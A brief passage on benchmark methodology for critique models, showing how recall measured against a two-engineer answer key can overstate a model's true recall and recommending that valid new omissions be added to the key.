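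The estimate is more useful for showing how far a recall figure could be wrong. Suppose a third reviewer, another critique model, finds eight of the 16 omissions that the two engineers listed and none that they missed. Its recall on the key is 50%, but its actual recall is 40% if there are 20 omissions in total and 27% if there are 30. When the model reports a valid omission that neither engineer listed, the tester should add it to the key and rescore every model. Otherwise, the benchmark will penalise reviewers for finding omissions that the engineers missed.
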